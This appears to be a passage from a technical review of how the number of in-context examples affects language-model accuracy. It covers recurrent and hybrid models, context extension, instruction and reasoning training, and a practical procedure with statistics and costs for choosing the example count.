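By that reasoning, recurrent models should do fairly well on film reviews, where nearly every example illustrates the same rule, and worse on Clinic-150, where only a few of the thousand examples show the right category.

### Recurrent and hybrid models in practice

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, compared seven models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters with 0 to 32 examples, averaging over five random draws. Three were transformers, two were purely recurrent (Mamba and Mamba-2), and two were hybrids. Hymba runs sliding-window attention and Mamba side by side in every layer, and Zamba2 adds one attention layer for every six layers of Mamba-2.

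Performance mostly levelled off after eight examples in every design. On tasks that required understanding a text, such as detecting hate speech, the transformers, Hymba and Mamba improved with more correctly labelled examples, while Mamba-2 and Zamba2 gained little. The presence of attention does not explain this difference, because Mamba is purely recurrent and Zamba2 is a hybrid that includes attention. When the researchers consistently swapped the labels, all the models learned the new rule, but the transformers gained most from additional examples.

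They also tested which parts of each model represent the task. They averaged each head's output over prompts with examples, then added that average to the head's output when the model processed prompts without examples. In both hybrids, adding the outputs of the attention heads improved performance much more than adding those of the recurrent parts. This is controlled evidence about which parts of a hybrid represent the task. The comparison between the seven models is only correlational, because the models had different training data. In addition, 32 examples are too few to test the predictions for large k.

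Other comparisons match the training more closely but don't vary the number of examples. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a 7B hybrid with Olmo 3 7B, a transformer trained on the same number of tokens with the same amount of compute. The hybrid averaged 55.1 on mathematics and 32.4 on code, while the transformer averaged 54.6 and 30.9. Falcon Mamba, a purely recurrent 7B model with a similar training budget but different data, scored 33.7 and 14.6. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) trained matched models with 3 to 24 linear layers for every full-attention layer, along with fully linear and full-attention versions, and tested them all without in-context examples.

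A proper test would give such matched models the same prompts with up to several thousand examples. It should include the two common hybrids described in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), which combine linear layers with either a few full-attention layers or sliding-window layers. The sliding-window hybrid keeps memory use constant, but none of its layers can look up an early example directly.

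The hybrid design probably does not explain why Qwen3.5 4B collapsed. The 27B version belongs to the same hybrid family and gained 30.3 points on the realistic images, the most of any large model tested. Qwen2.5-VL 3B, an ordinary transformer, collapsed in much the same way.

### Mistral's sliding window

Tang and colleagues suggest that Mistral 7B kept improving on PURE because its training used a sliding window. But stacked windows only approximate what full attention does directly, so they can't by themselves explain why Mistral did better than the full-attention models. A better argument would be that a window makes each layer spread its attention over fewer tokens, which limits dilution.

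A sliding window can affect results only when the prompt is longer than the window. In shorter prompts, each token can attend to all the tokens before it, so the calculation is the same as full attention. The original Mistral 7B had a window of 4,096 tokens, enough for more than 100 of PURE's short sentences, so the window can't explain the gains from prompts that fit within it. Tang and colleagues list a 32,000-token context but don't state which release they used, and later releases dropped the sliding window.

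Mistral's scores did not always rise steadily with more examples. Its score on MagpieMath and its macro F1 on the twelve-category version of PROMISE both peaked and then declined. The sliding-window explanation is a conjecture, and most of the evidence is against it. Researchers could test it by training two models that differ only in whether they use a sliding window.

### Stretching the context window

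A transformer also needs information about each token's position. Most current models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which splits each vector into pairs of numbers. It rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with some pairs rotating faster than others. When the model compares two tokens, the result depends on the difference between their angles, and therefore on the distance between them.

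Prompts longer than the training texts cause problems. Suppose a slow pair makes a quarter turn over 4,096 tokens, the length of the longest training text. At 16,384 tokens it completes a full turn, producing angles that never occurred in training. Dividing every position by four would bring the angles back into the trained range, but it would also make neighbouring words harder to distinguish, because the fast pairs would turn less between them.

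YaRN, a widely used extension method, slows down the slow pairs, leaves the fast ones alone because they have already passed through every angle many times, and partly adjusts those in between. It also makes attention slightly sharper, which counters dilution. Developers usually follow it with some further training on long texts.

Tang and colleagues credit YaRN and two stages of extension training for DeepSeek-V3's improvement between 120 and 160 examples on the twelve-category task. But the whole PROMISE collection contains only about 12,000 words, so prompts with 160 examples used a small part of the model's 128,000-token window. Both Llamas and Gemma 3 4B have windows of the same size, yet their scores fell steeply on this task. DeepSeek-V3 is also far larger than those three models, which could explain the difference. The effect of YaRN is therefore another conjecture, and comparing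 the same model before and after the extension could test it.

A model can't necessarily use the full length of an extended window. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, cite earlier work which found that models use less than their advertised window when training gives them too little exposure to the longest distances between tokens. A text of 8,192 tokens contains 8,191 pairs of adjacent tokens but only 192 pairs that are 8,000 tokens apart. Even a model trained entirely on full-length texts therefore gets little training on the longest distances, which it has to handle to use the first examples in a very long prompt.

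### Longer training texts

Training for a longer window can also lower the score with few or no examples. Uzunoglu and colleagues compared short-window and long-window versions of Phi-3 (4,000 and 128,000 tokens) and OLMo 3 (8,000 and 65,000). The long-window versions scored consistently lower with the usual 2 to 10 examples and also with none, so the gap did not come only from poor use of examples. The long-window versions had also received additional training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of window length.

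To isolate the effect of training window length, researchers trained small models from scratch, with 20 million to 750 million parameters, on books of at least 65,536 tokens. Each model read 10 billion tokens in total, with a training window of between 512 and about 32,000 tokens. Accuracy on SuperGLUE and on multiple-choice questions was highest with windows of around 2,048 tokens, while the best window for predicting the next word in ordinary text was around 8,192. Beyond those lengths, performance declined at all four model sizes, and changing the position encoding did not alter the pattern. Performance declined even though longer windows required more computing. The 259-million-parameter model took about 28 hours of processor time to train with the shortest window and 83 with the longest.

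This is controlled evidence of an inverted U as the training texts get longer. The test prompts contained no examples, so the curve does not directly show the best number to include. A model trained on 8,192-token texts does not necessarily work best with 8,192 tokens of examples.

Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that when the training text already contains the useful information, a model can use it from there and has less need to store it in its weights. To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6B to 14B parameters with eight documents before each question, and varied how many of the eight came from the same subject as the question. Models trained with more documents from the question's subject did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but they did worse without documents and were more easily misled by documents that supported a wrong answer.

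Putting more examples in each training prompt had a similar effect on two of four artificial tasks. In simple operations on binary digits and on strings of letters, tiny models trained this way relied more on the examples at test time, even when those examples followed the wrong rule. In digit arithmetic, their reliance did not change, and in a simple cipher it changed only at the largest number of examples.

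If large models behave this way, training on informative contexts should lower their zero-shot scores and make them respond more strongly to examples, good or bad. This could raise the best number of examples when the examples are reliable. Nobody has tested this prediction across a range of example counts. The few-shot results for Phi-3 and OLMo 3 show that a handful of examples doesn't make up for the loss.

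### Examples that look unlike the training data

A prompt can also be unfamiliar because of its content. In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, Yin and Wang (2025) used chains of letters with numerical values, in which B might be one more than A, and C two more than B. They trained small GPT-2-like models only on short fragments of these chains, such as A and B, mixed with unrelated letters. In the test, the models had to write out a whole chain, such as A to C, with up to four complete chains as examples. The longest chains had 15 letters.

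Without examples, the models almost never produced a complete chain. They could usually produce the right value for the next letter but not identify which letter came next. One example showed the order, and accuracy rose sharply. With more examples, accuracy levelled off or fell, so in some settings one example worked best.

Yin and Wang attribute the fall in performance to the growing difference between the test prompts and the training data. If a model is trained on fragments of 4 letters and tested on chains of 13, each example contains 9 extra letters. Four examples contain 36 extra letters, but the last three add no new information about the order.

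A follow-up experiment tested shorter chains on models whose accuracy had fallen after one example. When the chains were close to the length of the training fragments, additional examples no longer lowered accuracy. The decline returned as the difference in length grew. The model and the number of examples were the same at each chain length, so this is the most direct evidence that a mismatch with training can create a peak in accuracy. But the longer chains were also harder and made the prompts longer. Separating these effects would require training another model on fragments as long as the test chains and giving it the same prompts.

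Large language models may face a similar mismatch when a prompt contains hundreds of solved examples in the same format. How unfamiliar such a prompt is to a model depends on how often similar lists appear in its training data, which developers rarely disclose. This mismatch could explain why the performance of models such as Gemini declines after many examples have been added, but that remains a conjecture.

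## Instruction tuning and reasoning training

Training after pretraining also affects how familiar a model is with lists of solved examples. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, including such lists. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good responses, so a plain description of a task is often enough. Reasoning training rewards the model for reaching correct answers after a long stretch of written working, which developers call thinking. Both kinds of training teach the model things that users once had to show it with examples. A model that can already do the task and give the answer in the right form gains little from an example but can still be misled by it, so its best number of examples may be zero.

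### Two models tuned without examples

The multilingual models BLOOMZ and mT0, introduced in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022), are an early case. Their developers fine-tuned older models on a large collection of datasets rewritten as instructions. In *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Zhang, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested both models with and without examples, and both did worse with examples in every case. The researchers attribute this to the tuning prompts, which contained no examples. Other developers have included examples in their tuning prompts to strengthen in-context learning.

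The test used only one random selection of examples. Three of the datasets were also in the tuning data, which probably raised the zero-shot scores on them, but performance fell on the other datasets too. The explanation is consistent with Uzunoglu and colleagues' finding that some tiny models relied more on examples after training with more of them. Confirming it would require tuning two copies of the same model on the same tasks, one with examples in the prompts and one without.

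### What an instruction can replace

Most chat models have had broader training than BLOOMZ, and examples can still raise their scores. Zhang and colleagues found that much of this gain came from changes in the format of the answers. Without examples, chat models often opened with phrases like "Sure! I can help you with that", which the scoring program could not match to the reference answer. When the researchers added an instruction about output format, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better on two question-answering datasets with no examples than with four examples and the original instruction. Llama 2-Chat gained less from the new instruction and still needed examples in most languages.

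The researchers also gave the models four examples with random answers. The table shows F1 scores on XQuAD, a reading test in twelve languages.

| Model | Right answers in the examples | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| XGLM 7.5B (pretrained only) | 25.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 2 13B (pretrained only) | 31.1 | 4.4 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 38.9 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 73.2 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4 with the instruction about form | 79.3 | 79.8 |

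The pretrained models continued the pattern in the examples, so nonsense examples led to nonsense answers. GPT-4, given a clear instruction, did equally well whether or not the examples contained nonsense. The examples may have helped it retrieve the task, but their answers did not improve its score.

The scoring method also affects comparisons between pretrained and chat models. On classification tasks, Zhang and colleagues used the permitted label that a pretrained model rated most probable as its answer, so the answer was always in the right form. Chat models had to write the label. On XNLI, a natural language inference test in 15 languages, four examples lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 44.3 to 40.5 percent and raised Llama 2-Chat's from 36.1 to 47.8 percent. Much of the chat model's gain could come from writing more answers in the right form.

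### Worked solutions for models that can already reason

A chain-of-thought example shows the reasoning as well as the answer. Such examples once brought large gains in mathematics, but *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the apparent gain in newer models came from a scoring error. The prompts told the models to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, but the usual scoring program for GSM8K ignored the box and took the last number in the response. Examples ending in "So the answer is" led the models to put their answer last, whereas the program often marked correct zero-shot responses as wrong.

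Once the program read the boxed answer, strong models no longer benefited from examples. Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing eight examples for GSM8K and for MATH, a set of competition problems. In most cases the examples did no better than the instruction alone, and sometimes they did worse. Changing the number of examples raised scores by only about 0.2 points, which means little in a single run. Solutions written by stronger models worked better than the standard ones but seldom beat the zero-shot prompt. Replacing half of the text in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference, so the models probably made little use of the solutions.

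Examples improved the reasoning of some weaker models, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. Size alone does not explain which models improved, since Qwen2.5 1.5B is much smaller than Llama 2 7B but did best without examples. Qwen2.5 is newer than Llama 2, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that it had already learned the kinds of reasoning shown in the examples during training.

### Up to 128 worked solutions

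None of those models was a reasoning model, and most of the prompts had eight examples or fewer. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four non-reasoning models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, and Qwen2.5 7B and 14B) and four reasoning models (Qwen3 8B and 14B, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek-R1) with up to 128 examples. The classification examples contained only inputs and labels. Each example for mathematics and DetectiveQA, a set of questions about detective novels, included a worked solution. A geometry example could be about 30 times as long as one from the classification dataset Banking-77.

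Chung and colleagues found that classification scores rose steadily with more examples, as in earlier many-shot work. When the examples were worked solutions, the non-reasoning models' scores were unstable and often fell, even for Llama 3.3 70B, while the reasoning models generally improved on mathematics. They conclude that a model needs reasoning training to benefit from long lists of worked solutions.

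Their plots for the smaller non-reasoning models rescale each curve by its own average and spread, so a one-point change can look as large as a twenty-point change. The actual accuracies, in percent, are less regular and include results for GPT-5.2, a reasoning model added in a later test. The last two rows are averages over five random orders and end at 90 examples instead of 128.

| Model | Task | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
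|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | Number theory | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | DetectiveQA | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Number theory | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | DetectiveQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Geometry | 23.6 | 22.2 | 26.0 | 32.8 (k = 90) |
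| Qwen2.5 14B | Geometry | 58.4 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 57.4 (k = 90) |

On geometry, all of Qwen3 14B's gain came between 64 and 128 examples, GPT-5.2 gained nothing, and the non-reasoning Llama 3.1 8B improved by 9 points. On DetectiveQA, Qwen3 14B got worse from 16 to 128 examples, but the scores are consistent with a test of 154 questions, in which case the drop would be five answers. The best evidence for a steady gain is a repeat of the number theory test with a new set of examples in five random orders. Qwen3 14B's score rose at every step, from 86.3 to 91.2 percent, while Qwen3 8B's rose from 83.5 to 88.0 percent at 64 examples and then slipped to 86.9.

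### What the solutions contributed

Chung and colleagues tested whether thinking helps a model use the examples by switching it off in the two Qwen3 models and giving them the same 128 examples. Accuracy on geometry fell from 73.1 to 65.8 percent for the 14B model and from 67.0 to 62.6 percent for the 8B model. Both also lost 3 to 5 points on number theory. On DetectiveQA, the 8B model lost 2.6 points and the 14B model lost none.

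Thinking usually helps with mathematics even when a prompt has no examples, so these losses don't show that the models needed thinking to use the examples. To show that, the advantage of thinking would have to grow with the number of examples, but the comparison used only one number. There is better evidence of a link in Qwen3 14B's results on geometry, where it wrote 24 percent less reasoning with 128 examples than with 16, while its accuracy rose. The examples may have reduced the reasoning it needed to find a method.

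In another test, Chung and colleagues kept every question and final answer but replaced all the solutions with a copy of the first one. This made little difference with 16 examples. With 128, it lowered accuracy on geometry by 1.3 points for Qwen3 8B and 2.5 for Qwen3 14B. They take this as evidence that the models learn procedures from the solutions.

Much of the gain remained after the replacement, however. From 16 to 128 examples, Qwen3 8B improved by 9.4 points with the proper solutions and 8.1 with the copied one, while Qwen3 14B improved by 6.9 and 3.6 points. Most of the 8B model's improvement and about half of the 14B model's therefore did not depend on solutions that matched their questions.

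Some of this effect may again have come from the form of the answers. GPT-5.2's 76 percent is surprisingly low for school-level competition problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-AI's earlier model R1-Zero reached 77.9 percent on the AIME, a much harder contest. Chung and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer, and geometry answers often contain fractions, roots or π, which a model can write in several correct ways. More examples would show the model more of the reference notation. Number theory answers are mostly whole numbers, so such errors are less likely, and GPT-5.2 scored about 90 percent there. Regrading the geometry answers with a program that recognises equivalent expressions would test this explanation.

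### Similar problems, order and authorship

Choosing examples by similarity improved performance on classification but reduced it on reasoning. Chung and colleagues compared the examples most similar to each question with the least similar ones, averaging results over five models. The most similar examples did better on Banking-77. On geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA, they did worse than both the least similar examples and the original set.

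They argue that similar questions can need different methods. One test problem asks for a length in a right-angled triangle with a line drawn from the right angle to the longest side. The retrieved example also shows right-angled triangles, but its solution relies on 60-degree angles, which the test problem lacks. Prompt order may also have contributed to the result, because the researchers put the most similar example first, farthest from the question. Wan and colleagues had also found that similarity was a poor guide for choosing examples in reasoning tasks.

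The order of the examples seemed to matter more as the number of worked solutions grew, whereas in classification it mattered less with more examples. Across five random orders on geometry problems, the standard deviation of Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy rose from 0.8 points with 16 examples to 1.6 with 90. Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 3.6 points with 16 examples to 8.1 with 32, and was 6.3 with 90.

Chung and colleagues suggest that abrupt changes of topic are to blame. They turn each example into a vector eᵢ and treat the list as a path from one vector to the next. The path's total curvature is

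Θ = Σ angle between (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) and (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ)

Across random orders of 128 mathematics examples, accuracy tended to be higher when the path through the examples curved less (a correlation of −0.55). An ordering method that searches for a path with short steps and gentle turns raised accuracy by up to 5.4 points.

Better ordering also changed how GPT-5.2's accuracy on geometry varied with the number of examples. In the original order, accuracy stayed near 75 percent at every count. In the smooth order, it was 81.2 percent with 16 examples and 76.0 percent with 128, so the smallest count tested was the best. Compared with a smooth order, a deliberately abrupt one lowered accuracy by 7.7 points with 16 examples but only 0.6 points with 128. Order therefore mattered less in the longer prompt, contrary to the general claim.

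The best count also depended on who had written the solutions. These are Qwen3 8B's average accuracies on number theory, in percent:

| Author of the solutions | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's authors | 83.5 | 85.2 | 88.0 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 86.3 | 89.6 | 88.2 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3 8B itself | 83.6 | 87.4 | 91.1 | 88.5 |

Qwen3 8B did best at first with the larger model's solutions, but its accuracy peaked at 32 examples and had dropped by 8 points at 128. With its own solutions, it peaked at 64 examples and reached a higher score. Chung and colleagues argue that a model uses reasoning most easily when the reasoning resembles what it would write itself. For example, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 36 percent at every number of examples when given its own solutions to geometry problems, even though all of them ended in a wrong answer. It never averaged more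 than 33 percent with the dataset's correct solutions.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the advice to leave examples out

DeepSeek advised users of its R1 model not to include examples in their prompts. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) repeats the advice on the grounds that few-shot prompts degrade performance on complex tasks, and recommends zero-shot or structured prompts instead.

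R1's training may explain the problem. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the training template for R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, as a short instruction followed by a single question. R1-Zero therefore practised without examples, much as BLOOMZ had, and earned rewards for correct final answers and for using the required layout. R1 itself went through further stages of training, and nobody has shown that the missing examples caused the problem.

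The advice does not hold for every task. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*, Huang and Wang (2025) asked models to sort Amazon reviews into five levels, from "Strongly Negative" to "Strongly Positive". The table gives accuracy in percent. The last two are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs.

| Model | k = 0 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 30 | k = 40 | k = 50 |
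|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 68.8 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 79.5 | 86.6 | 81.7 |
| R1 distilled, 32B | 65.0 | 69.5 | 73.1 | 73.3 | 75.5 | 77.7 | 79.3 |
| R1 distilled, 70B | 60.3 | 62.8 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 71.1 | 67.7 | 69.5 |

R1 did better with examples than without them at all six counts. Its peak at 30 is less certain, because Huang and Wang used a single set of examples at each count and gave it to every model. Three of the seven models peaked at 30, so the 30-example set may simply have been a good one.

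Examples lowered R1's accuracy on a task with fully stated rules. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) described penalty shoot-outs and asked models who had won. Some prompts changed the rules, for example by giving a point for each miss. An updated R1 answered every question correctly without examples, but only 88 to 98 percent with three solved examples, depending on the rules. Most of the other 13 models also got worse.

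The comparison is unfair to weaker models because Albright and colleagues drew the few-shot questions from the half that models had found hardest. The harder questions could account for much of Gemma 2 27B's fall from 48 to 7 percent on one set of rules. They explain R1's losses poorly, since R1 had made no mistakes on any set of rules. The researchers suggest that the models were unfamiliar with the few-shot format, but they do not settle on a cause.

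### Why the results disagree

The findings about worked solutions conflict less than they seem to, because Cheng and colleagues tested only non-reasoning models, and Chung and colleagues also found little reliable benefit for most models of that kind. For reasoning models, whether examples help depends first on the baseline used for comparison.

Chung and colleagues report accuracies starting at 16 examples, so a rise from there to 128 does not show that examples work better than an instruction alone. Accuracy could fall between zero and 16 examples and then recover without reaching its original level, in which case zero would be the best number and DeepSeek's advice would also be correct. Nobody has shown that R1 follows this pattern on mathematics, but the published scores can't rule it out.

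The range of example counts tested also matters. Qwen3 14B's gain on geometry appeared only after 64 examples, so an experiment that stopped at eight would have missed it. The type of example explains less, since bare labels helped R1 with reviews and worked solutions gave mixed results even within one model.

Among the tests of R1 that include a zero-shot score, the task most likely explains the difference in results. The shoot-out prompt contained every rule the model needed, while the review prompt named five categories without saying where "Positive" ended and "Strongly Positive" began. The people who labelled the reviews had drawn that line, and the model could learn where it was from examples but not by reasoning from the category names.

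### Rules that the model has to find

If this explanation is right, a strong reasoning model should gain most from examples when the prompt leaves out the rule. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tested this with altered arithmetic. In one version, every result is 5 too high, so 123 + 10 = 138. Others swap digits, exchange operators or change the number base. Models that answered with ordinary arithmetic scored about 20 percent, because the altered rule sometimes gives the ordinary answer.

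The table shows the models' average accuracy, in percent, when they were given only examples. A dash means that no score was reported for that number of examples.

| Model | k = 0 | k = 8 | k = 64 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 73.3 | 83.3 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 18.9 | 61.4 | 64.3 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 40.3 | 44.3 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8 | 40.8 | 46.8 | 51.1 |
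| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0 | 29.1 | 34.7 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.4 | 28.5 | 32.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 3.9 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 1.8 |

The two reasoning models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, gained the most. O'Brien and colleagues describe both models' scores as levelling off at around 32 examples, but GPT-5 still improved by 4 points between 64 and 512. This gain is about three times the variation between test sets, so it is probably real.

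Llama 3 8B's accuracy dropped sharply after 128 examples, as the prompt approached the limit of its context window, which could hold at most 256 examples. Its score also varied with the wording of the instruction, with a standard deviation of 14 points at 64 examples. The drop may therefore be due more to how this model handles long or unusual prompts than to the number of examples.

Stating the rule removed most of the need for examples. GPT-4o-mini scored 71.4 percent with the rule and no examples, compared with 47.2 percent with 512 examples and no rule. When the prompt included the rule, adding 512 examples raised Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy only from 81.7 to 81.8 percent and lowered the accuracy of the two smallest Qwen models by 3.4 points each. GPT-5 still improved, from 83.7 to 96.4 percent. One sentence in the prompt can reduce the best number of examples for a model from several hundred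 to nearly zero, though even a strong reasoning model may benefit from seeing a stated rule applied.

Examples can also supply specialist knowledge that is hard to put into a sentence. In *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?*, Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify structures and defects in microscope images of materials such as steel and titanium alloys. Sixteen examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 52.2 to 73.5 percent. Qwen2.5-VL 32B got worse with examples, so they do not always help, even when the subject is unfamiliar.

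Additional training can weaken a model's ability to learn from the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues compared the general Qwen2.5 7B with a version adapted for mathematics. Without examples, both scored between 19 and 20 percent on the altered arithmetic. With eight examples, the general model scored 29.1 percent and the mathematics model 25.3 percent. With 64, the general model rose to 34.7 percent, while the mathematics model fell to 20.4 percent. Its extra training probably strengthened its tendency to do ordinary arithmetic, which the examples were meant to override.

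## Choosing the number of examples for a given model

On the altered arithmetic, the general Qwen2.5 7B and its mathematics version scored almost the same without examples, but only the general model improved much with 64 examples. A user could hardly have predicted this from a description of the two models. The dependable way to find a model's best number of examples is a sweep, which tests the model at several counts on the user's own task.

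### How to run a sweep

1. Start at k = 0, with an instruction that defines the categories and the form of the answer. A sweep that starts at one example can't reveal that examples hurt.
2. Space the other counts geometrically, for instance 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The gain from an extra example usually shrinks as k grows, so going from 4 to 8 tends to matter more than going from 60 to 64. If the largest count scores highest, extend the range.
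3. Draw several random sets of examples at each count, balance the labels, and build each larger set by adding to a smaller one. If the choice of examples moves the score with a standard deviation of 5 points, an average over five sets still has a standard error of 2.2 points.
4. Test every count on the same items, and record how many answers the scoring program can't read.
5. Choose the smallest count whose average is within one standard error of the best average.
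6. Compare the chosen count with zero examples, or with the prompt now in use, on fresh items.
7. Repeat the sweep when the model, the task or the way of selecting examples changes.

Invented results for eight sets of examples show how step 5 works:

| | k = 0 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 81.0 | 85.2 | 87.1 | 87.9 | 88.2 | 87.0 |

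If the scores of the eight sets at k = 32 have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, their average has a standard error of 1.7/√8, or 0.6. The rule then chooses 16, the smallest count that averages at least 87.6. With two sets, the standard error would be 1.2 and the rule would choose 8. The rule therefore tends to choose fewer examples when the sweep is noisy, which is reasonable when examples cost money. A user who cares more about accuracy should test more sets.

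Step 6 matters because the winning score is partly luck. *The Price of Choosing Examples* proves a limit on this bias for prompts built by repeated testing. The limit is of order √(κ/k), where κ measures how much information about the data has entered the prompt through the selection, and k is the number of selected examples behind the reported score. A simpler standard bound applies to sweeps. If a user tests m fixed prompts on n items and keeps the best, its accuracy is exaggerated on average by at most

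√(ln m / 2n)

With 2,000 items, that is 2.1 points for six prompts and 4.2 points for a thousand. Fresh items are therefore even more important when searching through many sets of examples than when comparing a few example counts.

### How many test items

To compare two counts on the same items, a user needs to know how often they disagree, meaning that the model is right with one count and wrong with the other. A pilot of a hundred items gives a rough estimate. If d is the share of items with a disagreement and δ is the difference in accuracy worth detecting, the number of items needed is

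n ≈ (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size. With d = 0.10 and δ = 0.02, n is about 1,960.

The two counts should then give different results on 196 items. The expected gap is 2 percent of 1,960, or 39 items, so the better count should be correct on about 118 of the 196 and the other on about 78. If the counts were equally good, the gap would have a standard deviation of √196 = 14. The expected gap is 2.8 times that, which is the 1.96 needed for significance plus a margin of 0.84 in case the observed gap is smaller than expected.

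| Difference to detect | 5% disagree | 10% disagree | 20% disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 155 | 310 | 625 |
| 2 points | 980 | 1,960 | 3,920 |
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,850 | 15,700 |

Testing each example count on different items would be wasteful, because detecting a 2-point difference at 88 percent accuracy would then take about 4,100 items per count. A test with 200 shared items and 10 percent disagreement between counts can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more.

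The formula compares two particular prompts. Comparing 8 examples with 32 in general also requires testing several sets of examples at each count, as in step 3.

### What one more point costs

Suppose that 50 examples score one point higher than 5 on the news-sorting task, where an example takes about 50 tokens. The longer prompt has 2,250 extra tokens, and the user gets one more right answer per hundred questions. The price of that answer is

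extra tokens per question × price per token / gain in accuracy

or, here, the price of 225,000 input tokens. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens, so each extra right answer costs 45 cents. The longer prompt is worth using if a mistake costs the user more than that.

With prompt caching, the provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and charges less when later questions reuse it. The costs in the table are for when the examples in both prompts are already cached, and they exclude the cost of filling the cache. The prices for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The prices for GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model released before the current GPT-6.2 series, come from OpenAI's price list.

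| Model | Input price per million tokens | Cached price | Cost per extra right answer | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $1.80 | 4.5 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.20 | 45 cents | 4.5 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | 2.3 cents | 0.2 cents |

Caching saves money only when questions arrive close together. Anthropic's basic cache lasts five minutes, and filling it costs 1.25 times the normal input price, so someone who asks one question an hour would pay more with caching than without it.

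Prompt caching also favours fixed sets of examples over examples retrieved for each question. On Fable 5.2, one retrieved example costs as much as 40 cached ones of the same length, so the right comparison for a given budget may be 5 retrieved examples against 200 fixed ones.

For a reasoning model, the output can affect the total cost more than the prompt does. Sonnet 5.5's output costs $10 per million tokens, so 2,250 uncached input tokens cost as much as 450 output tokens. If examples of that length shorten the model's reasoning by more than 450 tokens, as they may have done for Qwen3 14B on geometry, including them lowers the total cost.

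### The Dynamic Demonstrations Controller

Several researchers have tried to automate the choice. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt in *Dynamic Demonstrations Controller for In-Context Learning*, after noticing that the best number of examples per category differed between models. On CommitmentBank, an inference task with three possible answers, OPT 13B did best with one example per category and OPT 30B, from the same family, with four. Two sizes of Cerebras-GPT and the largest GPT-3 did best with two. These peaks are uncertain because scores at the best counts had standard deviations of up to 12 points across random draws. The models differed more clearly when they rated films on a five-step scale. As the number of examples per category rose from one to eight, OPT 13B kept getting worse and GPT-3 kept improving.

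Their controller takes a labelled training set, a list of counts to try, and a vector for each text. For each count, it works as follows:

1. It draws 25 random sets of examples (5 for one of the models).
2. For every set, it picks one test item per category from the remaining data.
3. It tests every set on all the items picked at that count and averages the accuracy.

It then selects the count with the highest average. The item picked in step 2 is the one with the highest value of

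−(distance to the set's average for its own category) + Σ (share of category c) × (distance to the set's average for category c)

where the sum covers the other categories. The picked item is thus a typical case for its own set and usually a less typical one for the other sets, so each set faces both familiar and unfamiliar items.

Across ten models and ten datasets, the controller improved accuracy by a relative 4.6 percent over the usual defaults, which were mostly four examples per category. GPT-3's average rose from 79.1 to 82.0 percent. However, much of the gain comes simply from testing different counts. In a comparison with four models, the researchers also chose the count using 100 to 300 randomly picked items. For OPT 13B, the best of these random versions reached 76.4 percent, compared with 76.6 for the controller and 74.5 for the default. The controller's largest advantage over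 the random versions was 1.6 points.

The controller's mistakes are the reason the sweep above differs from it. On short opinion phrases, the controller chose one example per category for OPT 13B when 32 would have been best, and accuracy fell from 75.0 percent with the default to 72.0 percent. On film reviews, it chose 32 per category for Cerebras-GPT 6.7B when one was best. Zhao, Pang and colleagues suggest that the vectors of short texts contain too little information for choosing good test items. Another likely cause is that the controller tests each count on different items, so a count can score highest because its items were easier. The controller also never tests zero examples.

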